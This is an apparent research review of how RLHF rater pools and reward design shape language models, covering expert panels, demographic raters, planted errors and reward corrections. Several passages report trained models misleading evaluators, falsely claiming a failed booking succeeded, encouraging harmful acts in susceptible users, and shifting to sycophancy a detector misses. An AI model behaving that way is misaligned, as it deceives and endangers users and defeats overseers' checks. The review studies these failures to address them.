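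Some of this would happen even if training improved the model, because as obvious failures disappear, errors that simple tests miss make up a larger share of the rest. But Wen and colleagues saw hardly any improvement. Perhaps the model couldn't write correct programs for many of the problems, and the best it could find were programs that passed only the easy tests.

The flawed rewards seem to be responsible, rather than reinforcement learning in general. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and the false positive rate rose much less.

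### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), argue that much of the effect comes from faults in the setup. They had planned to build on the experiment, but noticed that their trained models chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then found two problems in the original code for the reading task. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the text. The model in training received only about the first 480 tokens of the text. When they had GPT-4o check these fragments, it judged that 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set lacked enough information to settle the question.

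A model in this position can rarely learn to answer correctly. It has to guess, and its reward depends on how plausible its argument sounds to a reward model that can't check the argument either.

Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with a general reward model, trained on people's preferences between all sorts of answers. With the original code, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original experiment. They then made three changes. They gave the full text to both the reward model and the model in training. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts. And they revised the instructions, so that the model reasoned before choosing an answer instead of justifying its choice afterwards. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%. (Their appendix gives a rise from 36% to 70% over the course of training and doesn't explain the difference.)

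Another run kept the new model and instructions but left out the text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the text accounts for most of the improvement. The critique defines exploiting the reward model as accuracy falling while the reward rises, and that no longer happened in this run. Its summary attributes the exploitation entirely to the missing text, but the text was missing here too, so the older model or the original instructions must have contributed.

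The definition also leaves out the possibility that a model gets better at persuading people while its accuracy stays at 50%, which is roughly what Wen and colleagues had found. Chandna and colleagues didn't run a new human study, so nobody knows whether the corrected model's remaining errors were harder to catch. Suppose its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the false positive rate still rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. People would then accept a wrong answer in 20% of all cases instead of 24%, a slight improvement overall, even though the wrong answers would be more convincing.

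The rerun also covered only one of the three settings, partly because each run needed eight powerful graphics processors for about three days. The other reading setting very likely has the same problem, since its reward model didn't receive the text either. The programming results are harder to dismiss, although the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they didn't retrain the programming model to check.

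Wen and colleagues responded in a statement that accompanied a version of the critique. They said they had left out the text to imitate real supervision, because people with limited time can't check every answer against a long article. Earlier experiments on supervising AI had also given the judge less information than the model. They defended the shortened texts by pointing out that popular training software often cuts inputs, and that companies without a leading laboratory's computing power may have to do the same. They stood by their description of the effect as unintended, but accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended.

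The reply makes sense for the reward model, because raters often can't see everything they need to check. In the example from Lang and colleagues, the log doesn't show that an installation failed. But Chandna and colleagues note that judges in one earlier experiment had help, such as a tool that verified quotations, and that the original paper never mentioned the missing text. The reply makes less sense for the model in training, because a company that wanted correct answers about a document would let the model read it.

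The finding that evaluators accepted more of the trained models' wrong answers still stands, whatever made the models write them. It is uncertain how often ordinary training produces models like these. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they consider the evidence stronger for ratings from users than from paid raters.

### Simulated users and a susceptible minority

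In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. The researchers started with a small Llama 3 model that already had safety training and gave almost no harmful answers in most of their scenarios.

In one scenario, the user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to rate the chatbot poorly when it admitted the failure. After a few rounds of training, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another scenario, users were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave a thumbs-up if the chatbot supported them, so it learned to encourage them.

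Real users wouldn't all reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues also varied the share who did. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the chatbot learned to encourage them and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It could recognise the susceptible users from background information, which typically suggested they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the information included no mention of gullibility.

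Such a small group can have this effect because the chatbot can reply differently to different users. Suppose encouragement scores one point more than good advice with susceptible users, and one point less with everyone else. If the chatbot had to give all users the same reply, encouragement would score 0.96 points less on average, and training would make it rarer. But if the chatbot can tell the two groups apart, each group's ratings affect only the replies to that group. With k at 5, as in the worked example, encouragement that starts at 1% of replies would rise to 60% among susceptible users and almost disappear among the rest. The size of the minority makes no difference in the ideal solution, although in a real training run a tiny group provides fewer examples to learn from.

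Averages can therefore hide the problem. In the version with 2% susceptible users, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement but improved scores on these tests. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the chatbot stopped lying and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

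The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward the same behaviour. The 2% is an assumption, and real conversations may contain weaker clues about who is susceptible. The experiment does show that training can teach a model to find and exploit such ratings if they exist, even with a simple method that isn't designed to do so. Williams and colleagues saw harmful behaviour increase in other models as well, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 suggests that real users' ratings can make a product more flattering, but OpenAI didn't report that the model singled out susceptible people.

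Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit in this way. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn what works on average across the pool. Raters who write their own requests are an exception, because a request can reveal something about its writer. With author-coupled rating, the model may therefore learn which people will reward a fault, which is a risk in addition to shared false beliefs.

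### Copies of a model trained on different people's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied the makeup of a rater pool directly in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They collected ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany, each of whom rated five AI answers for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The requests all touched on gender, and the answers came from a model without safety filtering so that raters would see some objectionable content.

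The researchers then trained copies of the same model on different groups' ratings. Each comparison used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups. They repeated this for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time.

| Groups compared | How the groups had rated answers | Difference between the trained models |
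|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Men saw 18% less toxicity | Toxicity 0.035 lower with women's ratings |
| Liberals and conservatives | Conservatives saw about 27% more emotional awareness | Emotional awareness 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings |
| White and Black raters | Black raters saw 44% more emotional awareness | Emotional awareness 0.046 higher with White raters' ratings |

The paper reports that these differences between models are small, about three and a half to five percentage points, but all three are statistically significant. In each comparison, the models trained on ratings from the group that was easier to satisfy scored worse, which fits the theory of blind spots.

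The result for emotional awareness is harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini's standard may have been closer to that of liberal or White raters. Black raters might have preferred answers that the other models gave less often, and GPT-4o-mini might not have classed those as emotionally aware. Its agreement with human experts is evidence against this bias only if the experts didn't share it. Each person also saw only five of the 1,761 answers, so two groups could have rated partly different answers, which could account for some of the gap between their models.

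How researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whether the raters were men or women. Training on every individual toxicity rating lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for majority verdicts and 0.039 for answers on which all raters agreed. Sample size is part of the reason. Raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, so keeping only unanimous verdicts would leave roughly 260. But averaging the ratings lowered the score by 0.229, almost as much as keeping them all, even though averaging leaves one rating per answer, as a majority vote does. The majority vote may have discarded information about how strongly the outvoted raters objected.

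*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) tested whether a more representative pool of raters produces a model closer to the public's values. One copy of a Llama model learned from the preferences of all 1,394 raters in the PRISM dataset. Another learned from a panel of 145, drawn by lottery with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, religion and other traits, as some countries select citizens' assemblies. GPT-5.2 then compared the models' answers against 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had helped to write.

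The model trained on the panel won 61.8% of its comparisons with the one trained on everyone. This is weaker evidence for representative pools than it seems, because the two models differed in other ways. The panel supplied only 5,737 comparisons, against 57,750 from the full pool, and both models trained for the same number of steps, so the panel's model went through its data about 20 times and the other model only twice. When Sana and colleagues shortened the panel's training to compensate for its larger effect on the model, the order of the results stayed the same and the gaps shrank modestly. The panel's quotas matched the American population, but only 56 of its 145 members took part from the United States.

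Another of their models, trained on the full set of comparisons, provides a better test. Its training weighted each rater's choices in proportion to that person's chance of being on a panel. Sana and colleagues proved that this weighting gives the same training objective as the average over all the panels the lottery could have drawn. If representativeness explained the panel's success, the weighted model should have done about as well, but it won only 52.0% of its comparisons with the model trained on everyone. Most of the panel's advantage may therefore come from repeated training on a small dataset, or from the particular 145 people the lottery picked. A model trained on 145 people chosen without quotas would have helped to settle this, but the main comparison didn't include one.

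### Side effects of training on a group's opinions

Ratings on one subject could also affect a model's behaviour on another. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to give the opinions of 13 groups of Americans, such as Democrats, Republicans, men, women and people with low incomes. For each survey question, they rewarded a reply that argued for the group's most common answer over one that argued for a different one. They then tested the models for sycophancy, using questions and posts that gave little or no hint of the user's background.

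Some of the posts described a conflict in which other forum users had decided that the author was in the wrong. Training on Republicans' opinions made all four models affirm these authors less, while training on Democrats' opinions made three of the four affirm them more. But training on Democrats' opinions also made all four models less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user challenged it, so it increased one form of sycophancy in most of the models and reduced another in all of them.

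Zhao and colleagues caution that the change in affirmation may reflect a group's opinions rather than sycophancy. A model that has learned a group's views on family obligations may affirm someone who posts about a family dispute because those views support that person's side. They also trained each version only once, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the pattern. And they didn't train models on randomly assembled groups, which would have shown how much the effects of two arbitrary sets of opinions can differ.

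The survey respondents never rated an AI answer, so this is only indirect evidence about rater pools. If ratings have similar side effects, a company could find that two pools are equally strict about flattery and still get different amounts of it from models trained on their ratings. Ali and colleagues looked for side effects with real ratings. Training on one group's toxicity ratings instead of another's didn't clearly change a model's emotional awareness, and training on a different group's emotional awareness ratings didn't clearly change its toxicity.

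### Which experiments change the pool

| Study | Where the training signal came from | What differed between the pools |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Human verdicts, Arena votes or two easy software tests | No controlled comparison of pools |
| Chandna and colleagues | A general reward model | Nothing |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Share of susceptible users |
| Ali and colleagues | Human ratings of AI answers | Gender, politics or race |
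| Sana and colleagues | Human ratings of AI answers | Mix of backgrounds, and in some cases the amount of data |
| Zhao and colleagues | Answers to opinion surveys | Politics, gender, education, income or marital status |

None of these experiments compares people who can spot an error with people who can't. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study evaluators of differing ability. Their two reward models for reading used ratings from different groups of people, but the groups also judged different material under different conditions.

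To test this directly, researchers would start with a fault they can count, such as dangerous advice about household chemicals. They would measure how well each rater spots it, form pools with different shares of spotters, and have every pool judge the same pairs of answers. They would then train several copies of one model on each pool's ratings, to separate the effect of the pool from chance differences between runs. In the worked example, when the share of spotters rises from 10% to 30%, the share of the trained model's replies that give the wrong answer falls from 73% to 19%. Even if the real effect were a quarter of that size, a few hundred test questions per model would probably be enough to detect it.

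## Trials of different rater pools and other remedies

A developer has to decide what it wants from raters before it can choose the right ones, because each of Coyne's three roles calls for a different pool.

When raters judge whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, they extend the designers' judgment. There is no right answer, and the company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks, so it should train raters to choose as its designers would, and it can overrule them when they don't. When raters judge whether an answer gives the correct dose of a medicine, they supply evidence. The designers know nothing special about doses, so they should recruit people who do and take even surprising verdicts seriously. In the third role, raters have authority. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. The election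 has a factual answer, but Coyne argues that refusing to give it raises a question of democratic legitimacy. The company should therefore ask a representative sample of the public and treat the result as binding.

Representative samples of raters also suit some factual questions, such as whether most people would be offended if a chatbot repeated swear words from a popular song.

The raters' role also affects how a developer should check their ratings. Comparing raters with the designers makes sense if their job is to extend the designers' judgment, but it defeats the purpose of a public sample, whose members are supposed to bring their own views. Unclear instructions can leave raters unsure which role they have. InstructGPT's raters had to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but Coyne points out that this wording leaves open whether they should apply company policy,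 their own standards or the community's.

Coyne recommends having a suitable pool of raters judge each quality of an answer separately. For the bathroom question, chemists could check the safety of the advice while trained staff judged its tone. The argument is philosophical, and Coyne doesn't test it on a model.

### Quotas and representative samples

Quotas change the mix of backgrounds in a rater pool. They can help when groups object to different things, but not when every group misses the same fault equally often. If 10% of people in every age group, ethnic group and income band know about chlorine gas, about 10% of any quota sample will know about it too, and the wrong answer W from the worked example would still get 59% of the votes.

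Coyne distinguishes a representative pool, which matches the population's proportions, from a diverse one, which covers a wide range of people. Diversity matters more for finding harms that only the people affected are likely to recognise. A group that makes up 2% of the population would have about three members on a representative panel of 145. If three randomly chosen panellists rated each answer, 94% of answers would have no rater from that group. To use the group's knowledge, a developer would have to make it more than 2% of the panel or send its members the relevant questions.

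The training trials described earlier give only modest support for changing the mix of raters' backgrounds. Ali and colleagues found small differences between models trained on different groups' ratings, and the success of the panel drawn by lottery probably had little to do with how representative it was.

In the ratings that Ali and colleagues collected, members of the same group also did not agree closely about toxicity. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives, 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men. One rater chosen to fill a quota is therefore a poor guide to how others in the same group would rate an answer.

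### Panels of specialists

*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped to develop the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, and wrote the marking criteria. GPT-4.1 then applies the criteria to each answer. This addresses raters' lack of medical knowledge, and it reuses the doctors' work, because a criterion written once can detect the same omission in every later model's answers.

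The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that two of OpenAI's models from April 2025 scored higher than physicians who answered the questions themselves. A developer therefore can't assume that an expert's own answer is the best available standard. The physicians may still be good judges, since writing a complete reply and recognising one are different skills.

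In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 of the physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between the criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. Removing the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points, so replacing such physicians would barely reduce disagreement.

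Adding missing details to a case, such as the patient's age or current medicines, may reduce disagreement slightly more than adding another doctor. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, which would raise a 20% chance of disagreement to about 39%. The odds didn't change when medicine itself had no settled answer. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

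Mental health specialists can disagree about what they are trying to achieve. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists score 360 AI replies to invented prompts on eight factors. Reliability ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors, where 1 is perfect and researchers often treat 0.4 as the minimum acceptable level. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, and least about those on ADHD.

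In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their scores by different clinical approaches, which prioritized immediate safety, keeping the person engaged, or the person's culture. Averaging the scores can hide this disagreement. Suppose a reply keeps a suicidal person talking but mentions the emergency number late. If one psychiatrist gives it 5 and another gives it 1, it averages 3, the same as a mediocre reply that both rate 3.

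Jafari and colleagues argue that a larger panel wouldn't resolve the psychiatrists' disagreement. It would show how common each approach is, which a study of three people can't, but someone would still have to decide which approach the chatbot should follow, and that isn't purely a question of evidence.

Some researchers work towards a consensus before testing models. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes a set of consensus labels and safety criteria for replies to people with psychosis. The researchers developed the criteria with psychologists and psychiatrists. Consensus labels give AI judges a clear target, but they are safest to use alongside the original verdicts, so that a narrow compromise doesn't look like unanimous agreement.

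### Sending questions to the right people

Experts can't rate everything, so a developer needs to send each question to people able to judge it. HelpSteer3-Preference did this by broad subject. This is harder when nobody realises that a question needs an expert. The bathroom question looks like housekeeping, so a system that sends chemistry questions to chemists might leave it with the general pool.

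Imperfect routing could still help. Suppose 90% of the specialists and 10% of the general pool can spot the error in W. W gets 11% of the specialists' votes and 59% of the general pool's. If half of such questions reach the specialists, W's overall share falls to 35%. Training would now make the error rare if the reward model learned a single preference across all these questions. But if it learned each question separately, training would still favour W on the half that the specialists never saw.

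A system could instead look for questions on which people are likely to disagree and send those to experts. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict physicians' disagreements from simple features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion. Given one split case and one unanimous case, their method picked out the split case 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A method using a numerical representation of the full text did no better than guessing. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a system that reached 78% for experts' disagreements about eye scans, so prediction may be easier when the task is more uniform. None of these methods would find an error that everybody misses.

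The HealthBench data don't show that physicians agree more when they judge cases in their own speciality. But Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's speciality from the cases the physician had judged, so they could easily have missed a real benefit.

Another remedy is to have people rate only answers to prompts that someone else wrote. This should reduce sycophancy if Shapira and colleagues are right in their untested conjecture that having people rate answers to their own prompts encourages it. But independent raters need enough context to understand the request, which may mean showing them more of a user's private conversation.

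### Planting known errors

Planting errors in answers is a direct way to measure which faults raters miss. OpenAI tested its contractors this way in the CriticGPT study, and a developer could hide similar tests among ordinary comparisons. The two answers should differ only in the planted error, as with two versions of the same cleaning advice, one with vinegar and one without. After choosing, raters could say whether they had noticed anything wrong.

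The results would show which kind of blind spot the pool has. If raters choose each version half the time and report no problem, they probably miss the fault. If they notice it but still choose evenly, they don't mind it. If they choose the faulty version more often, something about the fault appeals to them. Training raters or using experts can help when raters miss the fault, but in the other two cases the developer has to change the instructions or reconsider whether it is a fault.

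A second test could put the fault in the better-written answer, as with W, to see whether style outweighs it. If raters chose W in 118 of 200 such comparisons, the developer would estimate that the pool prefers it 59% of the time, give or take about seven percentage points, which is precise enough to show that the pool favours the faulty answer. That would also be a reason not to rely on majority voting. Coyne notes that the reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem, under which larger groups decide better, can justify majority verdicts on facts. But that reasoning requires individual raters to be right more than half the time.

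The developer can also use planted errors to identify the spotters. In 20 comparisons like this one, a spotter would choose W about once and another rater about 13 times, so the two would be easy to tell apart. The developer could then give the spotters more of these questions, instead of screening raters by agreement, which would remove the spotters.

Testing a rater on 20 kinds of fault, with 20 comparisons for each, would take 400 comparisons, or more than 50 hours at eight minutes per comparison. The developer could measure the pool by testing only a sample of raters, but that wouldn't find every rater who can spot the faults. The developer also can't plant faults it hasn't thought of.

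### Keeping individual ratings

Developers can also change how they process the ratings. Ali and colleagues reduced toxicity most when they kept all the ratings or averaged them. Using only the first rater's score for each answer was much less effective, and a majority vote was only slightly better than that.

When the researchers reduced the five-point ratings to two categories, the drop in toxicity was about 18% smaller. The two-category version left out neutral ratings, so some of the difference may come from having less data.

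Jury learning, which Coyne describes as an example of the authority role, keeps track of who gave each rating. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed it in 2022 and applied it to toxic comments. Their system learns to predict how each rater would judge a new comment, and the developer decides which people or groups make up the "jury" and in what proportions. In the worked example, spotters make up 10% of the pool, but a jury of six spotters and six other raters would give W only 35% of the votes. This works only if the developer knows who the spotters are and the system predicts their votes correctly on new questions.

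Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that counting minority groups' labels properly lowers a classifier's measured performance. This drop isn't necessarily a flaw, since a classifier that ignores those labels can look accurate when the test answers leave them out too.

Distributional reward models give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed them to deal with hidden context. Suppose everyone values one answer at 1, while nine in ten people value another at 2 and the tenth values it at −6. The second answer has the higher average, 1.2, but a cautious developer could judge answers by the low end of the range and choose the first. In their tests, judging by the low end made reward models less likely to favour harmful answers to jailbreak requests. The method can show that people disagree about an answer, but not whether the minority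 knows something the others don't or just has different tastes.

PEBS, the method that Raj proposed in 2026, corrects for personal scoring habits. Some people rarely give more than 60 out of 100, while others start at 80. For each person, PEBS estimates

predicted score = slope × reward + offset

The offset shows how generous the person is, and the slope shows how strongly their scores respond to the reward model's. Estimates from a few ratings are unreliable, so PEBS moves each one towards the average for all raters. The weight on a person's own estimate is

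weight = variation between people / (variation between people + uncertainty of the estimate)

In the PRISM data, people's offsets have a variance of about 116, and a single rating has a noise variance of about 552. With five ratings, the uncertainty is 552 / 5, or about 110, so the weight is 0.51. If someone's scores are 20 points above the average person's, PEBS adds about 10 points to its prediction with five ratings and about 16 with 20.

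PEBS reduced the typical error in predicting PRISM scores from 25.5 to 23.3 points, or 8.58%. The reduction was 5.88% in a stricter test that left out whole conversations. Most of the gain came from adjusting the offsets, an adjustment that works even when the reward scores are scrambled. Predictions got worse for 28% of people.

PEBS almost never changes which answer ranks higher, because multiplying all of one person's predicted scores by a positive number and adding a constant keeps them in the same order. Accuracy in picking the preferred answer was 68.34% with and without the correction. If the reward model ranks the vinegar answer first, it will stay first for almost everyone.

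The size of the gaps between scores can still affect training. Raj reports that in a reinforcement learning test, training on uncorrected rewards broke down as the model moved further from its starting point, but training on corrected rewards did not. In another test, Raj used PEBS to relabel the preference data and retrained two models. The models became 9 and 13 percentage points better at identifying which answers new people preferred. Neither test measured whether the models made fewer mistakes that raters overlook.

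### AI judges and simulated raters

AI judges are raters too, with their own biases and gaps in knowledge. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, between 55% and 75% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which a jury of several models reached a reliability of 0.47, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. These are good results for a cheap substitute, but matching experts' average agreement doesn't show that an AI judge catches the same errors they do.

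Some developers ask models to imitate particular groups of people. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026), for example, introduces a safety benchmark of 43,050 samples in which language models imitate raters from different demographic backgrounds. This would be a cheap way to fill demographic quotas if the imitations were accurate.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested such imitations by having 23 open models rate how offensive, polite or intimate various texts were and comparing the results with 43,402 ratings from 971 people. When given no profile, most models matched White raters more closely than Black or Asian raters, and all of them matched people with a college degree best.

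The researchers then told the models to answer as a member of a particular group. This improved the match with that group's raters for most of the base models, which had no training in following instructions. For instruction-tuned models, the kind developers would normally use as judges, it made little difference on average, but it improved the match for some groups and worsened it for others. When these models rated offensiveness, asking them to answer as a Black person lowered their match with Black raters by 0.074, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

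The instruction-tuned models seemed to exaggerate differences between groups. With offensiveness ratings rescaled from 0 to 1, Black raters scored texts 0.052 above the overall average, but a Black rater's profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were very close to the average, yet a woman's profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that such profiles should not replace recruiting people from the groups concerned.

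Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, are less worried about AI judges. They compared three models, which were given no demographic profiles, with human raters on four datasets. The estimated chance of a model agreeing with a rater was between 46% and 55% for every group. How much the human raters disagreed with each other predicted whether a model would agree with any one of them far better than that rater's group did.

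The two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest, because both used the same collections of offensive comments and polite emails. Brown and colleagues also found that models tended to agree more with White raters on these two collections, but the pattern reversed on another dataset. Which raters a model agrees with by default may therefore depend on the texts and the people who rated them. Neither study tested today's leading models.

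There is less direct evidence on which errors AI judges share with people. Occhipinti and colleagues cite work showing that answer order can change an AI judge's verdict and that models have some human-like response biases. But OpenAI's AI critics caught many planted bugs that its contractors missed, so the errors don't overlap completely.

How much an AI judge adds to human ratings depends on how many of the same errors both miss. Suppose people miss 60% of planted errors and an AI judge misses 30%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 18% of the errors. If the judge misses only errors that people also miss, both miss 30%, and the human ratings add nothing to detection. Developers can measure this overlap by giving people and AI judges the same planted errors. Adding more AI judges from similar models may help little because, like similar human raters, they tend to miss the same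 errors.

### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward model's scores instead of collecting new ratings. When a user has stated something false, training subtracts a penalty from every answer that agrees:

corrected reward = reward − λ × agreement

Here agreement is 1 if the answer endorses the false claim and 0 otherwise. The smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common is

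λ = (1/k) × ln(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of corrections)

or zero if this is negative. As before, k is the optimisation pressure and an answer's weight is exp(k × reward). Suppose W in the worked example agrees with a false claim by the user. It has a weight of 6.2, C has a weight of 1, and k is 5, so λ is 0.36. That exactly cancels W's lead, and the model keeps giving W 30% of the time. Shapira and colleagues proved that, of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one stays closest to the result of ordinary training. It isn't designed to push sycophancy below its starting level.

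Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so they also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false claim. Both versions need a detector that reliably recognises when the user is wrong and the answer agrees with them. Many answers agree only by implication or omission. Lay raters often failed to recognise endorsement in the study by Chi and colleagues, so a detector trained on lay raters' labels could miss the same cases as the original ratings.

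Training with a penalty on detected agreement can increase the agreement that the detector misses. Suppose the starting model corrects the user in 70% of answers, agrees openly in 20%, and agrees by implication in 10%. Both kinds of agreement score 0.36 points above a correction, but the detector catches only the open kind. With the penalty, open agreement falls to 13% of answers while implied agreement rises to 41%. Total agreement rises from 30% to 54%, but the detector would show a fall from 20% to 13%.

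Shapira and colleagues derived their penalty mathematically but didn't train a model with it. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several answers. That supports the basic idea, but picking among finished answers doesn't show whether a model trained with the penalty would learn to avoid the detector.

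### Better predictions and better models

A model that predicts ratings more accurately can also reproduce the raters' blind spots more closely. In the worked example, a model that perfectly predicted the pool's choices would still give W 59% of the votes. It therefore matters whether researchers tested a remedy on ratings, on a reward model or on a trained chatbot.

| Remedy | What researchers have measured | Has it changed a trained model? |
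|---|---|---|
| Ratings from different groups | Toxicity and emotional awareness | Yes, slightly |
| Panel drawn by lottery | Match with publicly chosen principles | Yes, but repeated training on less data may explain it |
| Keeping or averaging all ratings | Toxicity | Yes, more than majority verdicts did |
| Specialist panels | Agreement between experts, scores of finished models | Not tested in these studies |
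| Planted errors | Errors that raters miss | Not tested |
| Distributional reward models | Ranking of harmful answers | Not tested on a chatbot |
| PEBS | Prediction of people's scores and choices | Yes, but not tested on faults that raters miss |
| Simulated demographic raters | Match with real groups' ratings | Not tested |
| Agreement penalty | Sycophancy in selected answers | Not tested in training |

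The clearest changes in behaviour concern toxicity, which many raters can recognise, and not errors that most of them miss.

### Costs and conflicts

Expert ratings are expensive. Having three people each spend ten minutes on every comparison in a dataset of 40,000 would take 20,000 hours. That would cost $320,000 at the $16 an hour that GlobalLogic paid some raters, and $1 million at the $50 an hour reported for some OpenAI assignments. Testing raters on answers with planted errors could show where the extra money would improve the ratings.

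Asking raters to explain their judgments adds to the cost. Arzberger and colleagues paid £9 an hour, which came to about £2.40 for each explained judgment. Notes about how a rater's background influenced a judgment can help explain it, but they can also reveal who wrote them.

Jury learning and PEBS require many judgments to be linked to the same rater, so neither works with fully anonymous data. Small groups are the hardest to protect, because a few details may be enough to identify a member. They are also the hardest to model. PEBS pulls people with few ratings most strongly towards the average, and Raj warns that this could weaken the signal from underrepresented groups. PEBS needs at least five ratings per person to do better than treating everyone alike.

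Representation can also conflict with accuracy. A random sample of the public will contain few people who can check a drug dose, while a panel of doctors has no mandate to settle political questions for everyone else. Coyne's separate pools avoid making one group do both jobs, but their ratings still have to be combined to shape a single answer. The chemists may want the warning about bleach at the top, and the staff who judge tone may want a friendlier opening. Coyne acknowledges that somebody has to decide how much each rating counts, and that this again raises the question of whose judgment to follow.
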